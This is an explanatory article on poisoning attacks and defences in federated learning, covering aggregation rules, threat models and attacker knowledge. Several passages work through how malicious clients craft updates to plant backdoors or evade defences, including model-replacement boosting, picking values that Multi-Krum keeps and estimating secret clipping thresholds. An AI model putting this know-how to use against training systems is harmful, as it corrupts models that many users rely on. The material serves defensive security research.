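# Adversary knowledge and realistic threat models in federated learning defences

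## Federated learning, poisoning and the parts of a threat model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold and do not share. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server combines these changes into one global model and sends it back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because typed messages and private photos are good training data but people are reluctant to upload them. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) lists applications including Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank.

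A server that never sees the data cannot check that a client trained honestly. A malicious client may send a change that spoils the model for everyone, or one that plants a hidden behaviour in it. Researchers call this poisoning and have proposed many defences against it. Many of these work only while the attacker does not know some detail of them, and their worth depends on how much protection remains once the attacker knows it.

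### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) breaks a typical round into five steps. The server first selects some of the eligible clients, for instance phones that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. It sends them the current global model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data, usually making several passes of stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the model's error on small batches of examples. The server then collects and combines the clients' updates, leaving out stragglers if enough others have reported. Finally, it applies the combined update to the global model.

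An update is the difference between the client's trained model and the global model it received. Write $w_t$ for the global model's parameters in round $t$, $S_t$ for the selected clients, $n_k$ for the number of training examples on client $k$, and $\Delta_k$ for that client's update. Federated averaging, the standard method, then computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \, \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}.$$

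The factor $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. With $\eta = 1$, the new global model is the average of the clients' models, each weighted by the amount of data it was trained on, as in McMahan and colleagues' original formulation. As Shejwalkar and colleagues note, the server has access to neither the clients' data nor its true size, so a client that overstates $n_k$ gains influence without falsifying any parameters.

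Who the clients are makes a large difference. In cross-device training, they are phones or other devices. Avent and colleagues give typical orders of magnitude of a million to ten billion devices in the population, 50 to 5,000 participants per round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds. A given device will probably take part only once in training a model, the server does not address it by any identifier, and at least 5% of participants drop out of each round. Cross-silo training joins perhaps 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, which the server can identify. They are almost always available and can take part in every round.

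If one hospital out of twenty sends strange updates for a month, the server has a record of them and somebody can telephone the hospital, but a phone that appears only once leaves the defender almost no evidence. Cross-device sampling also makes the number of malicious clients vary by chance from round to round. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the population, some rounds will contain none of its clients and others several. A defence that tolerates "at most $f$ malicious clients per round" therefore relies on an assumption about sampling as well as one about the attacker.

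### Two ways in, two kinds of damage

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies poisoning by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning the attacker inserts or alters training examples, while in model poisoning the attacker controls the model's parameters directly, which in federated learning means writing the client's update.

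Label flipping is the simplest case of data poisoning. In a task to recognise the ten handwritten digits, the attacker might relabel every image of digit $y$ on a client as $9 - y$, so that zeros become nines and ones become eights, and then let the client's software train as usual. The software computes a correct update from false data, so the attacker can only send updates that some set of training data would produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model containing the function $\max(x, y)$, whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No training data can make that gradient 50, but a model poisoner can write 50 into the update directly.

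Model replacement, which Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) introduced in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, shows what that freedom is worth. The attacker prepares a corrupted model $w^*$ and wants the server to adopt it whole. In the notation of Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, malicious client 1 sends

$$\Delta_1 = \beta\,(w^* - w_t), \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}{\eta\, n_1}.$$

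The boost $\beta$ exactly undoes the dilution that averaging would cause. Substituting $\Delta_1$ into the averaging formula gives $w^*$ plus the honest clients' contributions, which are small once the model has nearly converged. With 100 selected clients holding equal amounts of data and $\eta = 1$, the boost is 100. The attacker has to know or guess that number, but a poor guess does little harm because a boost of 80 still moves the global model 80% of the way to $w^*$. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 malicious clients to make the model produce the attacker's chosen words half the time, compared with 400 for data poisoning.

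Attacks also differ in the damage they aim to do, independently of how the attacker gets in. An untargeted attack lowers the model's general accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a character-recognition model that reaches 85% accuracy without an attack and 78% to 82% under untargeted attack, depending on how many clients the attacker controls. A backdoor attack causes chosen errors on chosen inputs without lowering general accuracy. In one example from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an image classifier labels cars with a racing stripe as birds and classifies everything else correctly.

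NIST describes backdoor poisoning as also requiring control of the inputs at test time, because the attacker must add a trigger pattern to the images it wants misread. This is true when the trigger is a small patch of altered pixels, but some cars already have racing stripes, so an attacker who uses the stripe as a trigger doesn't have to alter any photographs. A wider definition of backdoor that includes such existing features is the useful one in federated learning, where the attacker may have no access to the model's users.

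NIST and Sun and colleagues both regard a general loss of accuracy as comparatively easy to detect, since routine performance monitoring will show it. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that an operator whose model scores 80% cannot know that it could have scored 85%. Both views seem right about different cases, because a collapse in accuracy is obvious, but a loss of a few points is visible only to someone with an uncorrupted model to compare against.

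### How the server combines updates

The aggregation rule is the function the server uses to turn one round's updates into a single change to the global model. Most rules are easiest to follow in an example with one parameter and five equally weighted clients. Suppose four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and the attacker sends 100. The honest clients' average is 1.05, so a rule does well if its result is close to that.

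The plain average gives 20.84. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one malicious client can set the result to any value under every rule that only adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights. Their proof assumes the attacker knows the honest updates. To force an average of exactly −5, the attacker subtracts the honest sum, 4.2, from −25 and sends −29.2. But an attacker that only suspects the honest values are around 1 can send −29 and still get −4.96. A defender who uses plain averaging therefore gains little by keeping anything secret.

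Most systems nevertheless offer plain averaging. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tabulates fourteen federated learning platforms from industry and universities. Eleven list no protection against poisoning, and the other three all list Krum, a rule explained below.

The mildest repair is norm bounding, which limits the norm of each update. The norm is the update's length as a vector, or its absolute value in one dimension. The server sets a threshold $M$ and either clips or rejects any update whose norm exceeds it. Clipping multiplies the update by $M / \lVert \Delta_k \rVert$, which shortens it to length $M$ and keeps its direction. Rejection drops the update altogether. With a threshold of 2 in the example, clipping turns 100 into 2 and the average becomes 1.24, while rejection removes the attacker's update and leaves an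 average of 1.05.

Rejection looks better only until the attacker learns the threshold. The attacker then sends 2, the server accepts it, and the average is 1.24 under either method. Sun and colleagues treated the two defences as equivalent because they assumed an attacker who knows the threshold. An attacker who doesn't know it can still send an enormous update to a server that clips, which will trim it to the largest size allowed. If the server rejects instead, guessing too high gets the update discarded and guessing too low weakens it. Keeping the threshold secret can therefore help a server that rejects, but hardly helps one that clips. However, rejection also discards updates from honest clients whose data happen to be unusual.

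The choice of threshold matters a good deal. Sun and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. Each round had 30 clients, including one attacker that tried to make the model read certain writers' sevens as ones. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a norm below 2. A threshold of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of performance on the main task, but a threshold of 5 failed to stop it. Sun and colleagues gave no method for finding an effective threshold in advance.

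Other rules use the order of the values instead of their size. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two of them in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The coordinate-wise median returns the clients' middle value for each parameter, which is 1.1 in the example. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the values of each parameter, removes a fixed fraction from each end, and averages the rest. If the server removes one value from each end, 0.8 and 100 are dropped, and the remaining values, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, average 1.13. Since both rules treat each parameter separately, a client's value may be excluded for one parameter and used for another.

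These rules limit how far the attacker can move the result. Whatever number it sends in place of 100, the trimmed mean stays between 0.97 and 1.13, and the median between 1.0 and 1.1. The limits come from the honest values, so they widen as honest clients differ more from one another. This heterogeneity is normal in federated learning because people use their phones differently.

Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, treats each update as a whole and picks one that has close neighbours. With $n$ clients of which at most $f$ are malicious, the server scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to it, and adopts the update with the lowest score. The proof requires $2f + 2 < n$. Krum ignores distant updates because two colluding clients can defeat a rule that sums the squared distances to all the others. One client sends a vector far away,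 which shifts the centre of all the updates towards it, and the other sends a vector at that shifted centre, which then has the smallest total.

In the example $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, so each score counts two neighbours. The values 0.8 and 1.3 both score 0.13, the values 1.0 and 1.1 both score 0.05, and the attacker's value of 100 scores over 19,000. Krum breaks the tie for the lowest score by choosing the client with the smallest identifier, which gives 1.0 if the honest clients are numbered 1 to 4 in ascending order of value.

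Krum keeps one client's update and wastes the work of all the others, so Multi-Krum averages several. Blanchard and colleagues built it by running Krum, setting the selected update aside and repeating the process on the rest. They also mentioned a faster variant, which computes the scores once and averages the $m$ best updates, but did not prove it robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved its robustness in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, using a score that counts one more neighbour than the original. Practitioners had by then long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum. In the example, the faster variant with $m = 4$ drops only the attacker's update and returns 1.05, the average of the honest updates.

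That perfect score reflects the attacker's choice of value more than the strength of the rule. Suppose the attacker sends 1.4 instead of 100. This value is closer to its neighbours than 0.8 is, so Multi-Krum excludes the honest client with 0.8 and averages the other four, which gives 1.20. The plain average of all five would have been 1.12. Against Multi-Krum, sending 1.4 therefore does more damage than sending 100, and more than it would have done with no defence at all. To find such a number, an attacker needs some idea of the rule and of the honest values.

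The table below compares the rules, with $f = 1$ for both forms of Krum. The last column gives the accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues report for each rule on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 clients whose data differ.

| Aggregation rule | What the server must set | Result if the attacker sends 100 | Result if it sends 1.4 | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
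| Average | nothing | 20.84 | 1.12 | 86.6% |
| Norm bounding (clipping at 2) | threshold | 1.24 | 1.12 | 86.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | nothing | 1.10 | 1.10 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean (one value per end) | number to trim | 1.13 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| Krum | $f$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 46.9% |
| Multi-Krum ($m = 4$ in the example) | $f$ and $m$ | 1.05 | 1.20 | 86.2% |

Krum performs well on the toy problem of five numbers on a line but very badly on the photographs, where a single client's update poorly represents a thousand clients with different data. The toy problem can show how a rule works, but not how much the rule degrades the trained model.

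### What the server may see

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol in which clients mask their updates so that the masks cancel when the server adds the updates. The server learns the sum, but nothing about any single update beyond what the sum reveals.

Secure aggregation protects privacy by giving the server only the sum of the clients' updates, since an individual update can leak information about the data behind it. This rules out most of the defences in the table, because a server that has only the sum can compute an average but cannot sort values, find a median or measure distances between clients. Norm bounding is a partial exception, because each client could clip its own update and attach a cryptographic proof that it had done so. In 2019, Sun and colleagues considered such proofs possible but had no efficient way to produce them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that secure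 aggregation makes the attacker's work easier, since the server can neither notice an odd update nor trace it to its sender.

How often this obstacle arises in practice is less clear than their argument suggests. Four of the nine industrial platforms in the table by Chen and colleagues list secure aggregation. A defence that inspects individual updates can therefore be used on some systems but not others, and its designers should say which systems it is meant for.

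### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model describes the attacker a defence is meant to withstand. Shejwalkar and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and NIST uses the same division for machine learning in general.

The goal is the damage the attacker wants, untargeted or backdoor, and it determines what an experiment has to measure. A model can keep its full accuracy while labelling striped cars as birds, so a test that reports only accuracy will miss the backdoor. Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the system, which may include the aggregation rule, settings such as the clipping threshold or $f$, the current global model, and the honest clients' updates. Capability includes how many clients the attacker controls, whether it can write their updates or only alter their data, how often they take part, and whether they can coordinate.

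An attacker's knowledge depends partly on its capability. An attacker that can write a client's update has broken into the device, so it receives the global model whenever the server selects that client. An attacker that only feeds false data to the device may never see the model. Breaking into devices is also harder than feeding them false data, so an attacker can plausibly control fewer devices this way.

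Theoretical work usually assumes that attackers know everything about the system. Blanchard and colleagues let malicious clients collude and know the aggregation rule and every honest update. Yin and colleagues also allow complete knowledge. Such clients, which can send anything, are called Byzantine, after a puzzle in distributed computing about generals who cannot trust each other's messages. The defences do assume a limit on the number of attackers. Krum needs $2f + 2 < n$, where $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, and the trimmed mean must remove at least as many values at each end as there are attackers.

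The five-client example shows how much the defence depends on that second condition. With one attacker, the trimmed mean stays between 0.97 and 1.13 even if the attacker has read the server's code and all the honest updates. Suppose a sixth client joins, also malicious, and both attackers send 100. If the server still trims one value at each end, it removes only one of the 100s, and the result is 25.85. The attackers didn't need to know the rule, only to have one more client than the server had allowed for. Evaluating any defence therefore means asking which assumptions about the attacker's knowledge it can drop, and what it must then assume about the attacker's capability.

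## What an attacker may know about the defence

An attacker's knowledge of a federated system can include the current global model, the honest clients' data and updates, the aggregation rule, its settings, any reference data the server keeps, and the server's random draws. The server sends some of these to every client, while the attacker could get others only by breaking in. How much a defence can rely on secrecy depends on which of these it needs to keep secret.

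### How each fact could reach the attacker

The global model is the easiest information for an attacker to get, because the server sends it to every client it selects. But in cross-device training, the attacker may see it only occasionally. If the server samples 1,000 phones per round from a population of ten million, an attacker who controls 1,000 of them would see the model in about one round in ten.

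Honest clients' updates are much harder to obtain. *Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) points out that clients send their updates only to the server, over channels they can encrypt. In cross-device training, the attacker doesn't know who the other clients are, and few parties besides internet providers could find out from network traffic. Chen and colleagues say that real systems rarely satisfy the assumption that outsiders can access honest updates.

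The attacker can estimate what other clients are sending by training its own clients honestly and treating the results as a sample. This requires suitable data, which an attacker that breaks into real phones gets from the phones, but one that registers fake clients has to find for itself. Huang and colleagues note that finding such data is realistic for a task like recognising common pets, but much less so for diagnosing a rare disease.

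Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning*, compared attackers that see the honest clients' updates with attackers that see only their own clients' updates. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, a fifth of them malicious. With trimmed-mean aggregation, the model reached 66% accuracy without an attack. An attack tailored to that rule reduced accuracy to 23% when the attacker saw the honest updates and to 32% when it did not, so the uninformed attacker caused about four fifths as much accuracy loss. A rule-agnostic attack showed the reverse, with accuracy falling to 37% under the informed attacker and 28% under the uninformed one. Extra knowledge cannot make an attacker weaker, because the attacker can ignore it. Either that attack made poor use of the honest updates or the results vary considerably between runs.

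Clients can train without knowing the aggregation rule, which runs on the server. But the provider may publish the rule to make the system more transparent and trusted, as Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) note in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. An employee could also leak it, or the attacker could infer it from how the global model changes. Guessing may be enough, because an attack prepared for plain averaging and for Krum would cover every rule listed by the fourteen platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed.

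Outsiders normally cannot read the configuration file that holds a rule's settings, such as a clipping threshold. The exception is a system with secure aggregation in which clients clip their own updates, because the server must then tell every client the threshold.

Some defences compare clients' updates with reference data that the server holds. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset in every round and gives less weight to client updates that differ from its own. The dataset never leaves the server, so an attacker would have to break in to copy it. But the dataset must resemble the clients' data to be useful, so an attacker who controls genuine clients already has similar data.

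Finally, the server may make random choices, such as which parameters to inspect. If it makes them after the updates have arrived, even an attacker that has read the server's code can know only the probabilities, not the outcome, when it sends its update. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences against inputs altered to fool a trained model, makes the same distinction when it lists what a defender might keep secret.

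### What published threat models assume

*XFED* (2026) sorts attacks by whether they use knowledge of the server's aggregation rule. Fang and colleagues had already considered attackers with and without this knowledge, and had separately varied whether the attacker knows the honest clients' data and models, covering all four combinations. They conceded that full knowledge of the honest clients is of limited relevance in practice, and used it to estimate an upper bound on the damage. An attacker that doesn't know the rule guesses one and computes its updates for that rule. Fang and colleagues found that these updates also work against other rules, to varying degrees.

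Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, combined the two questions into four attackers:

- **Rule and updates:** the attacker knows the aggregation rule and every honest update. This attacker has little practical significance, but a provider can use it to test its own rule.
- **Rule only:** the attacker knows the rule and estimates the honest updates from the data on its own devices.
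- **Updates only:** the attacker sees the honest updates but doesn't know the rule. This case gives an upper bound for rule-agnostic attacks.
- **Neither:** the attacker has to estimate the honest updates and do without the rule.

On CIFAR-10, without access to honest updates, their tailored attack reduced accuracy by 45.6% and their rule-agnostic attack by 44.5%, so knowing the rule added about one point. Yet they also report that the attacks of Fang and colleagues have no noticeable effect when the attacker doesn't know the rule, which is hard to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' finding. How much an attacker gains by learning the rule seems to depend heavily on how good its rule-agnostic attack is.

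Later work disagrees about which attackers are realistic. *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Krauß, König et al., 2024) assumes that the attacker knows the server's code and the details of any defence, and criticises earlier evaluations for using unrealistically weak attackers. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (Bi, Li et al., 2024) also aims for a realistic attacker, but assumes one that knows the global model and nothing about the aggregation rule. It excludes attacks that require knowledge of the rule as impractical.

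Bi and colleagues assumed that the attacker does not know the server's aggregation rule, and this affected their results. They trained detectors for spam text messages and Android malware, and tested three attacks that do not depend on the rule. With 1% of clients malicious, the most damaging attack reduced the spam detector's accuracy by 1.52 percentage points, which they consider minor. All three attacks keep malicious updates close to honest ones so that a robust aggregation rule will not discard them. This precaution was unnecessary because the server used plain averaging, and a single client can move an average to any value. An attacker that knew or guessed there was no defence would have sent far larger updates. The small loss is therefore due at least as much to the attacks staying close to honest updates as to the system being safe.

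*FedRDF* (Mármol Campos, Gonzalez-Vidal and colleagues, 2024) likewise assumes that attackers know nothing about the aggregation rule, but it leaves the case where they do to future work, without calling it impractical. Its rule uses a Fourier transform to find, for each parameter, the value around which the clients' values are most densely packed. Under an attack that did not take the rule into account, the accuracy of a model that reads handwritten characters fell only from 85% to 81% as the malicious share of clients rose from zero to nearly half. These tests do not show what attackers could do by choosing values that move the densest point.

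An attack is more worrying when it requires little knowledge, because more people could carry it out. The attacker in Huang and colleagues' work knows neither the defence nor the honest updates and has no real data, yet it often cut accuracy by more than half. The attacker in *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) learns only from the global model that the server publishes. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025), which concerns systems where clients add random noise to what they send, includes an attacker that doesn't know how many honest clients there are. When a defence paper restricts the attacker's knowledge in the same way, it tests the defence against fewer attackers.

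The defence *FLAegis* (2025) assumes that malicious clients can see one another's updates but not those of honest clients. This restriction is easier to justify than assuming the attacker does not know the defence's rule, since honest updates travel over encrypted channels, whereas the rule may be in a published paper.

| Source | Proposes | What the attacker knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
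| Fang and colleagues | attacks | rule and honest updates, in the strongest case | either or both, in other cases |
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | attacks and a defence | rule and honest updates, in the strongest case | either or both, in other cases |
| Krauß and colleagues | an attack for testing defences | server's code, details of the defence | |
| Yan and colleagues | a defence | honest updates in some tests, workings of the defence in others | honest updates in the remaining tests |
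| *FLAegis* | a defence | malicious clients' updates | honest updates |
| Mármol Campos and colleagues | a defence | malicious clients' updates | rule, honest updates |
| Bi and colleagues | an application | global model | rule, honest updates |
| *Stealth by Conformity* | an attack | global model | rule, honest updates |
| Huang and colleagues | an attack and a defence | global model | rule, honest updates, any real data |

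Many of these works call a well-informed attacker "white-box", but the term has no fixed meaning. Yan and colleagues use it for an attacker who sees the honest updates, and Bi and colleagues for one who knows the global model's parameters. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against altered inputs, it means full knowledge of the system. A claim that a defence withstands white-box attacks is therefore uninformative unless its authors list what the attacker knew.

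### Kerckhoffs's argument, premise by premise

The usual reason for assuming an informed attacker comes from cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for military ciphers. One is that the system must not need to be secret, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. Security then depends on the key, a short piece of information that the correspondents agree on and can change. Kerckhoffs based this requirement on facts about armies, so its relevance to federated learning depends on whether similar facts hold there.

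Kerckhoffs begins with how long a cipher must stay in use. He says many ingenious schemes will do for a brief exchange between a few people, but army commanders need a system that works indefinitely, and they cannot change their conventions whenever they like. Federated training also runs for a long time, often thousands of rounds, and a provider may use the same server code for many models. But the provider can replace its aggregation rule overnight without telling the clients, which an army with codebooks in the field could not do.

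The next premise is that whatever many people hold will eventually leak. Kerckhoffs uses "secret" to mean the physical part of the system, such as tables, dictionaries and devices, and explicitly excludes the key. If too many people carry these materials, any engagement may put a copy in enemy hands, even without a traitor. Kerckhoffs mentions the war in Spain under Napoleon, when a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help recapture Mequinenza and Lerida.

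The parallel with federated learning is weakest here, because clients don't need to know the aggregation rule the way every officer needs the codebook. An attacker who captures a phone gets the training program and the global model, but learns nothing about how the server combines updates. The provider's small group of engineers knows the rule, as does whoever wrote the software library or paper they took it from, who may have made it public.

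Kerckhoffs also relies on a distinction between the system and its key, which people must be able to remember without notes and change at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, observe that readers often forget the requirement that the key be changeable. Kerckhoffs thought this requirement essential but warned against relying on it. Some officers argued that a cipher only had to resist for three or four hours, since the key could always be changed. Kerckhoffs replied that this advantage was deceptive in a long campaign, and that an enemy who finds a key can immediately read every other message sent with it.

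In the same pages, Kerckhoffs also argued that military schools should teach codebreaking openly, even if neighbouring countries copied it, because officers who have studied it avoid the blunders that give keys away. Similarly, in federated learning, outsiders can look for flaws in a rule only if they know it.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* applies the principle to machine learning and concludes that a defender cannot reasonably expect to keep the algorithm secret. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends assuming that every attacker at least knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. Both papers are about attacks on trained models, which an attacker can often query as many times as it likes. A malicious client can test the aggregation rule far fewer times because each test takes a training round, and the other clients' updates make the result harder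 to interpret. It still seems right to assume by default that the attacker knows the rule, mainly because rules come from published research.

### What could serve as a key

A defender who must assume that the attacker knows the rule may still keep some information secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* requires that such a secret be easy to replace and that an attacker be unable to extract it by querying the system. Good cipher keys have two more useful properties: they have too many possible values to guess, and a nearly correct guess gains the attacker nothing.

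The aggregation rule is easy to replace, but there are few to choose from, and each new global model gives the attacker evidence about which one is in use. A threshold is just as easy to replace, but its useful range is narrow. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, it ran from about 2 to somewhere below 5. An attacker that knows this range can assume a value near the low end and be close to the true threshold, which, unlike being close to a cryptographic key, gives it most of what it wants.

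Reference data is hard to replace, since the server would have to collect a new clean dataset each time. The server's fresh random draws are the closest thing to a key, because each draw expires at the end of the round and learning an old one doesn't help the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* allows a defence to keep such draws secret, as long as the attacker may know their distribution. But hiding a draw protects the model only if the server would treat the same update quite differently under different draws. Otherwise the attacker can prepare for a typical draw.

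### Secrecy as an extra layer

Kerckhoffs's requirement is that a system should not need secrecy, but this doesn't mean that everything must be published. A provider whose defence would still work if attackers knew all of it can withhold some details, so that attackers waste effort on guesses. In cross-silo training, where the server knows who each client is, a bad guess may also identify the attacker. However, withholding details gives clients less reason to trust the system, and fewer outsiders look for its flaws.

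In RECESS, a defence by Yan and colleagues, the server sends each client a test in place of the true aggregate in some rounds. To make the test, the server scales the client's own last update to length one and changes its direction slightly. An honest client responds by moving steadily towards what suits its own data, whereas a malicious client that recomputes its attack tends to change direction sharply. The server lowers the trust score, and therefore the weight, of clients that respond suspiciously.

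An attacker that knows about the tests can try to spot them. It compares what it receives with its own last update and with an estimate of the true aggregate, and stops poisoning when it suspects a test. The secret here is which rounds are tests. Yan and colleagues measured what happened on a handwritten-character task when the attacker used this strategy:

| Test rounds | Attacker sees honest updates? | Accuracy if the attacker ignores the tests | Accuracy if it tries to evade them |
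|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | 79.8% | 34.6% |
| 10 | no | 79.4% | 64.8% |
| 200 | yes | 81.1% | 80.1% |
| 200 | no | 80.5% | 81.5% |

Without an attack, the model reached about 82% accuracy. When the defence used ten tests, knowing about it let an attacker that also saw the honest updates reduce accuracy by a further 45 points, compared with 15 points for an attacker that did not see them. Each kind of knowledge made the other more useful, so a study that gives the attacker only one at a time may underestimate both. With 200 tests, knowing about the defence reduced accuracy by at most one more point. The defence therefore relies mainly on secrecy when it uses ten tests, but secrecy adds little when it uses 200. The stronger version requires the server to run 190 more test rounds, in a task that trains for 1,500 rounds.

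### What knowing a threshold is worth

The same comparison gives an exact meaning to the value of a secret threshold: the damage an attacker can do when it knows the threshold, minus the most it can expect to do when it doesn't. Suppose that $n$ clients have equal weight and that the attacker controls one. It has chosen a direction in which to push the model, and has only to choose the size $s$ of its update. Measure damage by how far its update moves the average. If the server clips updates at a threshold $M$, the damage is

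$$d_{\text{clip}}(s) = \frac{\min(s, M)}{n}.$$

If the server instead rejects updates larger than $M$, the damage is

$$d_{\text{reject}}(s) = \begin{cases} s/n & \text{if } s \le M, \\ 0 & \text{if } s > M. \end{cases}$$

This ignores the small change in the average when the server drops an update. An attacker that knows $M$ sends exactly $M$ and does damage $M/n$ in both cases.

If the server clips updates at a threshold $M$, an attacker gains nothing from knowing $M$, because it can do the same damage without that knowledge by sending an enormous update.

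Under rejection, if the attacker regards $M$ as random, the value is

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\left( \mathbb{E}[M] - \max_s \; s \cdot \Pr(M \ge s) \right).$$

Keeping the threshold $M$ secret never increases the attacker's expected influence, because an update of size $s$ gets through only when $M$ is at least $s$. Suppose the attacker thinks that thresholds of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely. An update of size 2 always gets through, for an expected influence of 2. Size 3 gets through three times in four, for an expected 2.25, while size 4 gives 2 and size 5 gives 1.25, so the best choice is 3. An attacker that knew the threshold would send an update of exactly that size and average 3.5. Secrecy therefore reduces the attacker's expected influence by 1.25, or about 36%.

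The attacker's uncertainty about the threshold is large only if the threshold might really be low, and a low threshold rejects more honest updates. With a narrower range of 3 to 4, the server would reject fewer honest updates, but an attacker could then send 3 every time and lose little.

A backdoor that works at full strength may stop working when the server clips the update, even though the update's direction stays the same. Sun and colleagues therefore also tested an attacker that trains its backdoor within the limit from the start. With 30 clients and a threshold of 3, this attacker keeps the change to the model below 0.1 during training, then multiplies it by 30 so that the update just fits within the threshold. The attacker uses the threshold to find a better direction, so knowing it has some value even under clipping. That value is probably small, since training for a slightly wrong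 threshold should produce nearly the same backdoor.

An enormous update may also stand out if the server records update sizes. To avoid this, the attacker needs to know how large honest updates usually are. This is separate from knowing the threshold, and the attacker can learn it from its own clients.

### Estimating a threshold that depends on the data

Many servers would adjust the threshold during training, because honest updates change in size. A server might, for example, reject any update more than twice as long as the round's median update. An attacker that stole the server's code and configuration files would find this formula but not the threshold itself. It could still estimate the threshold by training its own clients honestly on the current global model, measuring the lengths of their updates, and doubling the median.

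This works better when the attacker controls more clients and when those clients are typical. Suppose the lengths of honest updates follow a bell curve with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.4, which puts about 90% of them below 2, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment. In a large round the threshold is then close to 3. An attacker with ten typical clients can estimate it with a standard error of about 0.3. If the attacker makes its update 0.5 shorter than its estimate, the update is accepted about 94% of the time. Its average accepted length is then about 2.3, counting rejected updates as zero, compared with 3 if it knew the threshold exactly. A hundred clients would give the attacker more influence and also a more accurate estimate, so it could leave a smaller margin and raise the average above 2.7.

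Heterogeneity helps the defender because it can make the attacker's estimate less reliable. If the attacker's ten phones belong to people who type in an unusual way, their updates may be longer or shorter than most, and the attacker cannot easily detect the resulting error. An attacker with fake clients and no real data cannot make the estimate at all.

An attacker can also shift a threshold computed from the round's updates, because the malicious updates enter the calculation. If a fifth of the clients are malicious and all send updates longer than the honest median, the round's median rises to the 62.5th percentile of the honest lengths. In the example, this raises the threshold from 3 to about 3.25.

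## Attacks designed against a known defence

An attacker that knows the aggregation rule can simulate it before sending an update. It can run the rule on a candidate update together with the honest updates, or an estimate of them, and adjust the candidate until the damage stops growing. Most published attacks tailored to a known defence solve versions of the same optimisation problem.

Number the clients so that the first $f$ of $n$ are malicious. Write $A$ for the aggregation rule and $\bar\Delta$ for the average of the honest updates that the attacker knows. The attacker then looks for the updates that solve

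$$\max_{\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_f}\ \bigl\lVert\, \bar\Delta - A(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_f,\,\Delta_{f+1},\dots,\Delta_n) \,\bigr\rVert .$$

Against a rule that selects updates, such as Krum, a malicious update must also be selected. Larger updates do more damage, but once the rule rejects them they usually do none. Finding the most damaging update exactly is impractical because a model may have millions of parameters and most robust rules are not differentiable. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore fix a direction $p$, set every malicious update to $\bar\Delta + \gamma p$, and search only for the best size $\gamma$.

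In the earlier example, four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.05. The attacker sends a fifth update to push the result upwards, and the server uses the fast form of Multi-Krum, which drops one of the five. The server drops the attacker's update at 2.05 and 1.55 but keeps it at 1.30. By trying values between 1.30 and 1.55, the attacker finds that the largest value the server keeps is about 1.43, which raises the result to 1.21.

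Against trimmed mean, the attacker doesn't need to search for a value, because any value above 1.3 gives the same result of 1.13. The server removes the attacker's value instead of the honest 1.3, so 1.3 stays in the average, while the server removes 0.8 at the low end.

### A fixed direction and a searched size

The attack by Fang and colleagues tries to push each parameter opposite to the way it would move without an attack. Let $s_j$ be $+1$ if parameter $j$ would rise without the attack and $-1$ if it would fall, let $w$ be the global model without the attack, and let $w'$ be the poisoned one. The attacker maximises $s^\top(w - w')$. Fang and colleagues also tried maximising the deviation regardless of direction, which worked against Krum but did much less damage against trimmed mean and median.

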